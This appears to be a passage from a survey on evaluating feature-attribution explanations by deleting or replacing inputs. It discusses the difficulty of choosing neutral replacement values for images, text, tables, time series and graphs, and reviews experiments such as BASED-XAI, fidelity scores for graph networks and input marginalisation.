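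With this kind of removal, a vision transformer about the size of the ResNet-50 mostly kept its predictions even when large parts of the image were gone. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The excluding criterion also began to separate the rankings. Removing inputs in the order of the transformer's own LIME ranking changed its predictions fastest, followed by the ranking for a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point. Using the ResNet's ranking or a random one had little effect.

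The ResNet ranking may have done poorly partly because LIME blacked out squares for the ResNet but dropped patches for the transformers. That difference can't explain why the tested transformer's own ranking beat the second transformer's, since LIME dropped patches for both. The second comparison is therefore the best evidence in the experiment that the test was detecting something specific to the tested transformer.

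The benefit comes from both the architecture and leaving patches out. A transformer given images with blacked-out squares was already less biased than the ResNet, and dropping the patches reduced the bias further. But the architecture alone is not enough. When Picard and colleagues filled in pixels on their vision transformer, its deletion rankings were as unreliable as the ResNet's.

Dropping patches meets the four demands better than any filling does. It adds no colour or texture, and it can't leak what a patch contained, though the shape of the gap can still reveal the object, such as the outline of a dog. An incomplete set of patches is also new to a transformer trained only on complete images. This seems to matter little in practice. When Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with half of the patches missing, it responded to missing patches much as the original did. A network with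 no patches left still has a default output, which can favour some classes over others.

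## Why a neutral value is harder to define outside images: text, tables, time series and graphs

A vision transformer can leave out part of a photograph without changing the rest. In other kinds of data, the remaining inputs often depend on the missing one for their meaning, and the usual replacement values are ordinary data. A zero in a sales record, for example, means a day without sales, so it doesn't stand out the way a black square does in a photograph.

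### Text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An experimenter can exclude a token by deleting it, replacing it with a special token, or setting its embedding to zero.

Deleting a word can change what a sentence claims, even though it adds no text. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Deleting "not" leaves "The film was good", and the probability falls to 0.05. An attribution that ranks "not" first is right, but the drop of 0.9 overstates the effect of losing the word. If the word were hidden instead, the original could have said "not good", "very good" or "quite good", and a sensible estimate of the negative probability might be 0.3. Losing the word would then account for 0.65 of the drop, and the opposite claim created by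 the deletion would account for the other 0.25.

A check for out-of-distribution inputs would not catch this, because "The film was good" is a fluent and common sentence. DeYoung and colleagues delete words in this way, so their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores include the effect. Deletion can even reverse the meaning of a single word. If a model splits "unwatchable" into "un" and "watchable", deleting the first token leaves "watchable", which is mild praise.

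Replacing a word with a mask token keeps its place in the text. Masked language models such as BERT are trained to predict hidden words, so they learn to treat the token as a stand-in for an unknown word. This makes it close to neutral for them, but only when few words are masked. BERT's training replaced about 12% of tokens with the mask token, while a retaining test that keeps the top tenth of a text masks 90%. The classifier being tested has usually also been trained further on complete texts, which may have changed its response to masks.

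Most chatbots run on models trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and these models usually have no mask token. If an experimenter adds one, its embedding is untrained, so its effect on the output is arbitrary. A row of underscores can be used instead, but underscores appear in the training data, in fill-in-the-blank exercises and censored documents, and those associations may affect the output.

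Two other special tokens have similar problems:

- The padding token fills up short texts so that a batch has equal lengths, and the model normally skips it. If the model skips the padding in place of "not", it still reads "The film was good", only with a gap in the numbering of the words. If it doesn't skip the padding, it processes a token that training gave it little reason to understand.
- The unknown token stands for words outside the model's vocabulary. Modern vocabularies can spell almost any word from pieces, so many models rarely or never meet it. In older models it stood mostly for rare words and names, which is a meaning of its own.

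A zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word, but the network still adds position information to it and processes the result as if it were a word. Integrated gradients often starts from zero embeddings, so a test that also uses them may favour that method, just as an image test can when it uses the same colour as the method.

### Tables

Zero is an extreme value in many table columns. A blood pressure of 0 describes a patient without a heartbeat, so a model trained on living patients won't give a meaningful output for it. In a yes-or-no column, zero usually means "no". Suppose an applicant got a loan partly because she had never defaulted, which the table codes as 0. Replacing that value with 0 changes nothing, so the test can't show that it mattered. The same problem occurs in images when the pixels of a black dog are replaced with black.

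Many experimenters first standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For blood pressure, zero then stands for the average patient's value instead of a reading that no living patient could have. The average is less extreme, but it still indicates a normal blood pressure. If a model predicted good health because a patient's blood pressure was normal, replacing that value with the average does not remove the information behind the prediction.

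Categories have no meaningful average to use as a neutral value. If a table codes "single" as 1, "married" as 2 and "divorced" as 3, the average of single and divorced is 2, the code for married. Most neural networks are instead given one-hot encoded inputs, where each category has its own column of zeros and ones. Averaging those columns describes a person who is, say, 30% single, 50% married and 20% divorced, and setting all three to zero describes a person with no marital status. The most common category is a value a real person could have, but substituting it changes nothing for people who already belong to that category.

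When columns in a table are correlated, replacing one value can make the row unrealistic even if each value is plausible on its own. Suppose an applicant is 22 and has worked for one year. If the median is 12 years of work, replacing the one year with the median implies that the applicant started at age ten. A value taken from a random row might be 30 years, which is more than the applicant's age. Taking both values from the same row avoids the contradiction, but the test then removes two inputs when the attribution may have put only one of them in the top-k set.

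### The BASED-XAI experiments

Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, compared replacement rules on one synthetic table and four public ones covering income, German credit, spam email and human activity recorded by sensors. They trained a small neural network on each table and ranked the columns with integrated gradients and two approximations of Shapley values, Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP. They then replaced the columns in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how well the network still classified the data.

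Their three rules replaced a value with the column's median, a random draw from the column, or the value furthest from the original. For categorical columns, they used the most common category instead of the median, and a different category chosen at random instead of the furthest value.

They compared the results with three controls:

- a random order of the columns
- a model trained on shuffled labels, whose performance shows what a model can achieve without any real information
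- four added columns of random numbers, which a good attribution should rank below every column that matters.

The most useful control for judging a replacement value is a model trained on shuffled labels. A model that has only lost information should end up guessing, so if it does worse than this control, the replacement values have probably pushed it towards wrong answers. On the synthetic table, the furthest value made performance collapse within the first 15% of columns and fall below the control's level. Without the control, the steep drop would have looked like evidence of a good ranking.

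The table shows the average area by which the curves fell below the level of the shuffled-label model, counting only columns ranked above the random ones.

| Replacement rule | Separate ranking for each row | One ranking for the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Median or most common category | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Random draw from the column | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Furthest value | 0.024 | 0.012 |

The median and the random draw passed this check about equally well, but the check can miss impossible records. The random draw treats each column separately, so it can still produce the 22-year-old with 30 years of work. The check detects such records only if they make the model do worse than guessing.

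Hameed and colleagues also varied the reference inputs of the attribution methods, and measured how far each ranking's curve fell below the curve for random order. With a separate ranking for each row, the gap was 0.229 for reference inputs from the opposite class, 0.195 for a sample of the training data, 0.081 for the median and 0.037 for the five most similar rows. With one ranking for the whole table, the gaps ranged only from 0.087 to 0.112. The reference input therefore matters most when explaining single decisions, such as a refused loan. But these averages include the tests with the furthest value, so some of the gap may come from a rule that was faulty in the same experiments.

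The income table has eight categorical columns, which one-hot encoding turns into 100. Replacing those one at a time creates records in which a person has two occupations or none. Hameed and colleagues instead added up the scores of the one-hot columns that came from the same original column and replaced those columns together with a valid value, which made the curves smoother.

### Defining neutrality by the model's output

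*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) chooses a neutral value based on the decision that the model supports, rather than looking for a value that seems empty. If a lender refuses every applicant whose predicted risk is above 0.5, then 0.5 is the neutral output, because it gives the lender no reason to decide either way. A neutral reference input is a record for which the model outputs 0.5.

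With more than one continuous column, infinitely many records qualify as neutral. In the model f = 2a + b, a and b can now be columns of tabular data with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the lender refuses applicants who score above 1.2, an applicant with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 is refused with a score of 1.3. The table shows three neutral records and the attribution each produces.

| Neutral record | Model's output | Score of a | Score of b | Larger effect |
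|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | b |
| a = 0.6, b = 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.9 | b |

Every pair of scores adds up to 0.1, the distance from the threshold, but which column mattered more, and in which direction, varies between records. A neutral output is therefore not enough to determine the attribution.

To choose among the candidates, Izzo and colleagues require each column to be equally far along its own range. For a model with a single layer, the search works as follows:

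1. Pick a percentile p, starting at 0.
2. Give every column with a positive weight the value at percentile p, and every column with a negative weight the value at percentile 1 − p. At p = 0, this is the record with the lowest possible output.
3. Raise p in small steps until the output is close enough to the threshold.

In the example, the output at percentile p is 3p, so the search stops at p = 0.4 and returns the record in the middle row. Izzo and colleagues prove that such a record exists if the model's output function and the columns' distributions are continuous and the output never falls as the weighted sum rises. Their rule is a sensible convention, but neutrality doesn't require it. It also ignores correlations between columns, so the record it returns may be impossible.

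Networks with hidden layers need many reference inputs. The procedure treats each unit as a small single-layer model and works backwards from the output, finding the inputs that would make each unit neutral. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each needs 100 reference inputs, and a third layer of ten raises this to 1,000. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

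The method was tested on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card customers. As more columns were replaced, only the neutral reference input made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero on both kinds of data. The confidence ends at zero by definition, because a fully replaced record sits on the threshold. Retraining the model after replacing the top-ranked columns gave better evidence. In that test, a sample of real records produced the best ranking on the synthetic data, and the neutral reference input produced the best one on the credit data. The method therefore ranks columns about as well as the simpler alternative, but it also gives the scores a clear meaning, since they explain why an applicant landed on one side of the threshold. If the lender moves the threshold, the scores change too, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

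*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learns its replacement values. In its example from an income table, a common choice of reference values led to an attribution in which having no capital gain was strong evidence for a high income. The paper treats this as plainly wrong. The result is implausible, but a model can learn implausible associations, so the example alone doesn't show that the attribution was unfaithful.

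### Time series

The order of the values in a time series carries information, so a replacement value has to fit the values around it. Suppose a shop sells 20 items on each weekday, 60 on Saturday and 50 on Sunday, and an experimenter wants to exclude Saturday.

| Replacement for Saturday | Value | What the altered week looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The shop was closed or had run out of stock |
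| Mean of the week | 30 | Saturday had half its usual sales |
| Last value carried forward | 20 | Saturday was like a weekday |
| Straight line from Friday to Sunday | 35 | The weekly peak moved to Sunday |

Each altered week is possible, and each could change a forecast for reasons other than the loss of information. *CoLaX* (2026) uses the straight line because it avoids artificial spikes at the edges of the replaced stretch. The line works for a slow trend but erases a weekly pattern. On a smooth stretch, it is so close to the original values that it removes almost no information.

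Zero is an especially risky choice of neutral value for time series because so many real series contain zeros. *Evaluating Generative Time-Series Models on Data with Point Masses* (2026) reports that 42.3% of the values in a benchmark of COVID-19 deaths are zeros from the period before the outbreak. A model trained on these series could learn that a run of zeros means the epidemic has not started. *When, Not How Much* (2026) describes a web-traffic dataset that stores missing values as zeros. Missing values make up 79% of its zeros, and no model can tell them apart from days when a page had no visits.

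Occasionally, zero has a physical meaning that suits the question being studied. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) compares three reference inputs for sensors on a wing section. Constant zeros represent no aerodynamic load. Replacing each sensor's signal with its mean removes the changes over time but keeps the differences between sensors, while subtracting the mean does the reverse. None of these is neutral in general, but an engineer can choose the one that removes the kind of information being studied.

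Evaluation measures for time series use very different replacement values. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes one measure that inserts random values and another that inserts values from the average series of the opposite class. Values from the opposite class are far from neutral, because they supply evidence for a different answer. Turning the series into tokens doesn't help much. *EXCODER* (2026) replaces stretches of such a series with an unknown token, which has the same weaknesses as in text.

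### Replacement values that suit one class and not another

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that a replacement value can work for one class and fail for another in the same dataset. They used two sets of engine recordings (FordA and FordB), measurements from silicon wafer production, and the electricity use of household devices. They trained two kinds of network on each dataset and tested five attribution methods with six replacement rules and constants from −2 to 2.

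Their score is the average gap between two probability curves, one from replacing the lowest-ranked points first and the other from replacing the highest-ranked points first. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the order made no difference.

On FordB, one network responded to the replacements for many class 1 series, while the scores for class 0 stayed close to zero under every named rule. An average over both classes hides this difference and depends on how common each class is. A method that scores 0.4 on one class and 0 on the other averages 0.2 when the classes are equally common, but 0.04 when the first class makes up a tenth of the data.

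Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the average score, which for two classes is half the difference between their scores. With two equally large classes, the result is the lower of the two scores. For occlusion on the FordB network, the penalized score was 0.015 when they replaced points with zero and only 0.039 with the best constant, 0.5. The rules with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes.

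Their explanation is that the network associates certain values with a class. If a flat stretch raises the score for class 0, flattening the most important part of a class 0 series supports the prediction, even if the ranking is right. One class may also be the default, so that a network trained to detect faults outputs "no fault" unless it finds one, and keeps that output whatever the experimenter removes. But the attributions could also be worse for one class, and these experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

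In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built series in which they knew where the evidence was. Each series was 150 points of random noise with a single pattern (a level shift, pulse, wave or trend) added at a random position. The classes differed only in the pattern's strength or length. The team then compared the replacement test with a direct measure of how well the top-ranked points matched the pattern's position.

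The direct measure was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but the replacement test was higher for the other class in six of eight. For example, when integrated gradients was tested on one network with waves of different strength, replacing inputs with zeros gave a score of 0.78 for the weak waves and about zero for the strong ones, even though the attributions located the strong waves somewhat better (0.26 against 0.17).

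The lack of a neutral value may explain part of this. Every training series contained a pattern, so removing it leaves pure noise, which belongs to neither class. The network must still pick a class, and series from the class it picks will seem unaffected by the removal. The direct measure is also imperfect. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a level shift from its edges alone, in which case a correct attribution would leave most of the pattern unmarked. The experiment shows that at least one of the measures is unreliable for comparing classes, and an experimenter with real data usually has only the replacement test. Reporting the score for each class separately takes no extra work and would at least reveal the problem.

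### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them. A graph neural network updates each node by combining messages from its neighbours, and usually repeats this several times. Attribution methods for these networks often score the edges. Removing an edge seems to need no replacement value.

But removing an edge can mean two things, as Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* The experimenter can delete the edge from the graph, or keep it and set its message to zero. Suppose a node averages the messages 9, 3 and 3, which gives 5. Deleting the first edge leaves two messages, 3 and 3, with an average of 3. Setting its message to zero leaves three messages, 0, 3 and 3, with an average of 2. Deletion changes the weight of the remaining messages, while zeroing adds a value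 that is averaged as if it were a real message.

The two versions give the same output if the network adds up its messages with fixed weights, because a zero doesn't change a sum. Di Mauro and colleagues tested a network of this type on nine datasets and found only rounding errors between the outputs. The two versions differ in common networks that weight messages by the number of neighbours or by attention.

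To see whether the choice of meaning affects evaluation, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges with two versions of integrated gradients, one for each meaning of removal, and tested both rankings under both meanings. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking caused the larger drop under the meaning it was built for. A ranking therefore tends to score better when the test and the attribution method remove edges in the same way, just as a ranking of pixels does when both use the same replacement colour. With another method, GNNExplainer, the same pattern appeared in only four of the 11 combinations, but repeated runs of that method often gave quite different rankings.

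Researchers must also choose what to remove as a unit. Networks usually store a bond as two connections, one in each direction, so removing only one leaves the other in place. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, the advantage of matching appeared in all 11 combinations for integrated gradients. They don't claim that either meaning of removal is correct. A chemist who asks what would happen without the bond needs deletion, and someone who asks what information travelled along it needs silencing.

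### Fidelity scores and their critics

Researchers who evaluate explanations of graph networks mostly use two scores, which *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) sets out. If p is the probability of the predicted class, G the graph and S the part that the explanation selects,

Fidelity+ = p(G) − p(G without S), and Fidelity− = p(G) − p(S alone).

Fidelity+ is the graph counterpart of comprehensiveness, so higher is better, and Fidelity− is the counterpart of sufficiency, so lower is better. Other versions compare accuracy instead of probability. The names are easy to confuse. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), for example, calls Fidelity+ "sufficiency", a term usually used for Fidelity−. Neither formula includes a random control or accounts for the size of S.

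Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, object that both scores run the network on graphs unlike its training data. Their example is MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, where a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) is the accepted reason for a positive label. To compute Fidelity−, the experimenter takes a network trained on whole molecules and gives it only the nitro group, a fragment with two bonds. The output may change because the fragment is unlike those molecules, even if the explanation is correct. *GInX-Eval* (2023) adds that this risk is greater for graphs than for other data because graphs are discrete. A bond must be either kept or removed, so there is no equivalent of blurring a photograph slightly.

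Zheng and colleagues propose smaller changes. For Fidelity+, they remove each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10%. For Fidelity−, they keep the whole explanation and remove each edge outside it with a probability of 10%. They average each score over many random draws.

They tested the scores on four datasets with known explanations, damaging these explanations step by step and checking whether the scores got worse as the damage grew. A perfect version of Fidelity+ would have a rank correlation of −1 with the damage. With one type of network on MUTAG, the original Fidelity+ had a correlation of −0.19 and the new one had −1. The new Fidelity+ was at or near −1 in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network. In the eighth, both versions had a correlation of +1, the opposite of the ideal.

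This is a clear improvement, although each correlation uses only six levels of damage, so a score only has to put six averages in the right order. The milder test also measures something different. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, removing each with a probability of 10% removes both in only 1% of draws. The new Fidelity+ would then stay close to zero even for an explanation that contains both edges, whereas removing the whole explanation would reveal their importance.

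### Absences that the model has learned

All these replacements fail in one of two ways. Some, such as zero sales, the most common category and "The film was good", are ordinary data, so the model treats them as evidence. Others, such as a zero embedding or a newly added mask token, never occurred in training, so the model has not learned how to respond to them.

Training a model on data with marked gaps does not fully solve both problems. *CoIFNet* (2025), for example, gives a forecasting model a second table that marks each value as observed or missing, so the model can distinguish a real zero from a gap. But the model also learns what gaps tend to go with. If a hospital orders a blood test only when doctors suspect an infection, patients without a result are healthier on average, and a model can learn to treat a missing result as a sign of health. Marking a sick patient's result as missing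 would then lower the predicted risk in two ways, by hiding the result and by implying that doctors saw no reason to order the test. A missing-value marker avoids this second effect only if the gaps in the training data are random, as they are when a language model trains on randomly masked text.

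## Replacing the fixed neutral value with samples, generated inputs or small adversarial changes

Since there may be no single neutral value, researchers have tried averaging the output over many replacement values, generating realistic replacements, masking only part of each input, and making the smallest change that alters the prediction.

### Averaging over draws from the data

The experimenter keeps the inputs in A, fills in the others with values drawn from the data, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The average output replaces f(x_A, r) in both criteria.

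*InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews two common ways to sample replacement values for removed inputs. Marginal sampling ignores the retained inputs, so in tabular data the experimenter copies the missing values from a random row. Conditional sampling depends on the retained inputs, so the experimenter copies only from rows that match them. The two methods give the same result when the inputs are uncorrelated.

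Suppose a table has two yes/no columns, a and b, which each equal 1 in half the rows and agree in 90% of rows. The model is f = a, so it never uses b. The output is 1 for a row where both equal 1.

| | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws that set a to 0 while b stays 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Average output when a is excluded and b retained | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Drop from excluding a | 0.5 | 0.1 |
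| Drop from excluding b | 0 | 0 |

Half of the marginal draws create a combination that occurs in only 10% of the real rows with b = 1. In other tables, marginal draws can create impossible combinations. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a husband who has never married, in census data.

Sampling from the conditional distribution avoids this, but it usually restores the 1 that the experimenter removed, so removing the only input the model uses barely lowers the output. The test that keeps inputs is also misleading. Keeping b alone gives an output of 0.9, compared with 0.5 when nothing is kept, so b looks almost sufficient for a prediction that doesn't depend on it.

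Shapley values computed from conditional draws have the same error. In the example, they are 0.3 for a and 0.2 for b, while marginal draws give the correct values, 0.5 and 0. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an experiment in which an input's correct score was zero, but its conditional scores spread further from zero as the inputs became more correlated.

According to *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), marginal draws are suited to explaining the model, and conditional draws to exploring relationships in the data. Faithfulness concerns what the model uses, which favours marginal draws. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that marginal draws can show whether a model depends on weight or on body mass index, which helps in finding errors in the model.

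Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional draws on the grounds that marginal draws can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. Suppose a lender's model ignores sex but uses an occupation column that is closely correlated with sex. Marginal draws give sex no importance, while conditional draws give it some. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know about that link, but the link isn't evidence that the model uses the sex column.

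The objection about incorrect explanations is harder to answer. The model f = a behaves sensibly on every combination of inputs because a formula defines it, but a trained network could output almost anything for a never-married husband. Marginal draws are therefore better for a faithfulness test only if the network behaves reasonably on such rows, which the experimenter usually can't check.

Some experimenters, including Hameed and colleagues, draw each missing column separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing columns. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated explanations based on such draws the clearest of the variants in its study. These clarity ratings don't show that the draws are more faithful.

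### What averaging leaves unsolved

Averaging over many sampled values can still leave an important input with no score, as in the black-dog problem. For a linear model, it has the same effect as using the average value, so excluding a pixel of average brightness changes nothing. Hsieh and colleagues prove that layer-wise relevance propagation, when averaged over several reference inputs, similarly gives no score to an input that equals their average.

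For networks, the problem seems milder with many reference inputs than with one. Hsieh and colleagues ran the insertion test on images of white handwritten digits with several replacement values. Integrated gradients, starting from black, scored 803 when the test also used black and 207 when it used white. Expected gradients, a version that averages over many reference inputs, scored 450 with black and 276 with white. It did worse than integrated gradients when the test used black, but its score depended much less on the replacement value.

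The average also takes many runs of the model. The experiment in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* used 500 draws for each conditional average. At that rate, comparing a 20-point deletion curve with the curves for 19 random orders would take 200,000 runs for a single prediction.

Conditional draws are also difficult because there may be no matching rows. Twenty yes/no columns have over a million possible combinations, so most tables contain few or no rows that match on all 20. To address this, Frye and colleagues train either a generative model that fills in the removed inputs or a model that predicts the average output directly from the retained inputs. They found that direct prediction performs better and is more stable but less flexible. In both cases, the test result depends on a second trained model, whose errors can look like errors in the attribution.

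### Filling gaps in photographs

An image generator can approximate a conditional draw for a photograph by filling the gap with content that fits the retained pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests attributions this way with an inpainting version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise, is a much simpler method of the same kind.

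Picard and colleagues show how a realistic filling can make a correct attribution fail the test. In their example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, so a correct attribution ranks the snow first. When the experimenter removes that snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image shows a dog surrounded by snow. The output hardly changes, so the attribution fails the excluding criterion.

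An incorrect attribution that ranks the dog first also fails, because the generator replaces the dog with snow, which gives the classifier more of the evidence it relies on. The retaining criterion might reward this attribution. If the generator learned from photographs in which huskies often stand in snow, it may add snow around the dog when the experimenter keeps only the dog. The dog would then appear sufficient, although the classifier is still responding to the snow.

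Picard and colleagues conclude that a generated filling is suitable only when the classifier relies on the object and not on its background. That makes it a poor general test, because people often compute an attribution to find out which of the two the classifier relies on.

They also show a photograph with two different masks, one of scattered pixels and one of more structured regions. The generator restored much the same picture from both, so two very different attributions would get similar deletion scores. One photograph doesn't establish how often this happens, but the more accurately any generator restores what was removed, the less the test can distinguish between attributions. Removing larger regions would leave the generator less to work from, but it would also fill more of the picture with invented content.

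### Filling gaps in text

Masked language models can do the same for text. Input marginalisation (Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to predict words for a gap and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by BERT's probabilities. A word's attribution is the difference in log-odds between the original output and this average. A full average would need 30,522 runs of the classifier for each word, one for every entry in BERT's vocabulary. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) used only the ten most likely words, which held between 81% and 92% of the probability on its three datasets.

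Kim and colleagues had reported that input marginalisation ranks words better than simpler methods. Pham and colleagues suspected that this result came from the test, which, like input marginalisation itself, used BERT to replace words. They compared input marginalisation with a method that deletes each word in turn, and ran the deletion test both with BERT's replacements and with plain deletion. The table shows the area under each deletion curve (lower is better) for classifiers of film reviews (SST-2) and of how two sentences are related (e-SNLI).

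| Data | Attribution method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Input marginalisation | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| SST-2 | Deleting each word | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI | Input marginalisation | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| e-SNLI | Deleting each word | 0.251 | 0.333 |

On both datasets, each method ranks first when the test removes words the same way the method does. Using realistic replacements did not eliminate this advantage. Pham and colleagues say the bias also exists in principle in insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, though their experiment measured only deletion.

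To reduce the influence of unfamiliar inputs, they also deleted the top-ranked words from the film reviews and trained new classifiers on what was left. With 10% of the words gone, accuracy was 74.6% for the ranking from deletion, 76.2% for input marginalisation and 89.2% for random words. Lower accuracy means the ranking found more of the useful words. Both methods did much better than random selection, but the evidence for a difference between them is weak. Of six comparisons, only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.037), and six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time.

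Input marginalisation also has a problem like the one with the husky, because it gives a score near zero to any word that BERT can confidently predict from the rest of the sentence. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is masked, so the average comes almost entirely from the classifier's output on the original sentence. If BERT restores the original word with probability q, the average drop in the classifier's probability can't exceed 1 − q, which is 0.0003 here. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random values three times, and the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time. Such cases are common, as BERT's top suggestion was the missing word between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

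Generated text may be more useful when many words are missing. Deleting one word lowered the film-review classifier's accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, which left little for BERT to correct. LIME hides about half the words, which lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill LIME's gaps, the resulting rankings did slightly but consistently better in the tests with retrained classifiers. They used only BERT's most likely word for each gap because averaging over combinations was too slow. Five gaps with ten candidate words each have 100,000 combinations.

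### Rewriting text to change the prediction

BERT's suggestions aim to fit the surrounding text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, instead use replacements that aim to change the prediction. Their method is meant for models that predict the next token. It works as follows:

1. Train a second language model, the editor, to fill masked gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label.
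2. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps to fit the label that the tested model rated second most likely.
4. If the prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The score is the percentage of tokens masked when the prediction changes, or 50 if it never does. A lower score is better. If an attribution ranks "not" first in "The film was not good", the editor could change the prediction by replacing that one word with "very".

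Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. One was fine-tuned for each task, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions. They counted an altered film review as out-of-distribution if the tested model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For the general version, 93 to 99% of the texts with words replaced by mask tokens were out-of-distribution, as were 20 to 81% of those with words deleted, compared with 1 to 11% of the editors' texts.

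Almost no text exceeded the limit for the fine-tuned version, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to corrupted text. It could also mean that fine-tuning made the measure unreliable, because a model trained to output labels may no longer give useful probabilities for ordinary sentences.

On film reviews with the fine-tuned model, one editor needed to mask an average of 33.5% of tokens using the gradient method's ranking, compared with 44.6% using a random ranking and 45.7% using integrated gradients. With the general model, it needed to mask 40.8% using the best ranking and 44.8% using the random one. On a set of news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for the general model. Random scores are close to the limit of 50%, which leaves little room to distinguish between poor rankings.

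The three editors gave mostly consistent rankings of the attribution methods, while other replacements gave inconsistent rankings for the general model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh count this consistency in favour of their approach. However, the editors had the same kind of training for the same task and could share the same faults, which weakens this evidence.

The test also measures something narrower than the excluding criterion does. The editor supplies evidence for another label instead of removing the information in a word, so a high-ranked word needs to be in a place where different wording could change the prediction. A gradient measures something close to this, which may help explain the gradient method's lead. The editor might also rely on a quirk of the tested model, such as a word that the model wrongly associates with one label, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. The method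 also requires training the editor and generating a new text at every step, which takes a lot of computation for long documents.

### Masking part of a word's vector

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, mask every word partially instead of masking some words completely. If the attribution gives a token the score a, between 0 and 1, their two measures treat its embedding vector differently:

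- Soft sufficiency keeps each number in the vector with probability a and sets it to zero otherwise.
- Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − a and sets it to zero otherwise.

If a word has a score of 0.8 and its vector has 100 numbers, soft sufficiency keeps about 80 of them and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 20. Neither measure needs a value of k, and both depend on the sizes of the scores, so two attributions with the same top two words can get different results if they score those words differently.

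Let p be the original probability of the predicted class, p′ the probability after masking, and p₀ the probability when every vector is zero. If p is above p₀, the measures are

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, p − p′) / (p − p₀), and

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p − p′) / (p − p₀).

For p = 0.9, p′ = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.5, both scores would be 0.5. Higher is better for both, unlike DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency, where lower is better. If masking raises the probability, soft sufficiency is 1, the same as when masking leaves the probability unchanged.

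Zhao and Aletras compared each attribution with a random one for the same text and counted how often a measure gave the real attribution the better score. Across four datasets and five attribution methods, soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and the ordinary version in 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but random guessing would be right half the time. Ties count as failures, and both measures cut off at zero, which makes ties more likely, so these figures may somewhat understate performance. Results also varied between datasets. On news articles, soft sufficiency gave the real attribution the better score only 29.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the ordinary version.

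A more serious weakness of the formulas is that they give perfect scores to an attribution that scores every word 1, which is useless as a ranking. Soft sufficiency then keeps the whole text, and soft comprehensiveness removes all of it. One of Zhao and Aletras's examples looks like a milder case. For a news story about softball, integrated gradients gave all the words similar scores. Ordinary comprehensiveness was almost the same as for random scores (0.186 against 0.194), but soft comprehensiveness was much higher (0.997 against 0.003). This gap may come from the overall size of the scores, though Zhao and Aletras see it as an advantage of using all of them. A fair random control would shuffle the attribution's own scores among the words, so that the total amount of masking stays the same.

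Partial masking takes little compute because it needs no second model, but it still replaces entries with zero. A vector with half its entries set to zero usually doesn't match any word, so the input can still be out-of-distribution.

### The smallest change that alters the prediction

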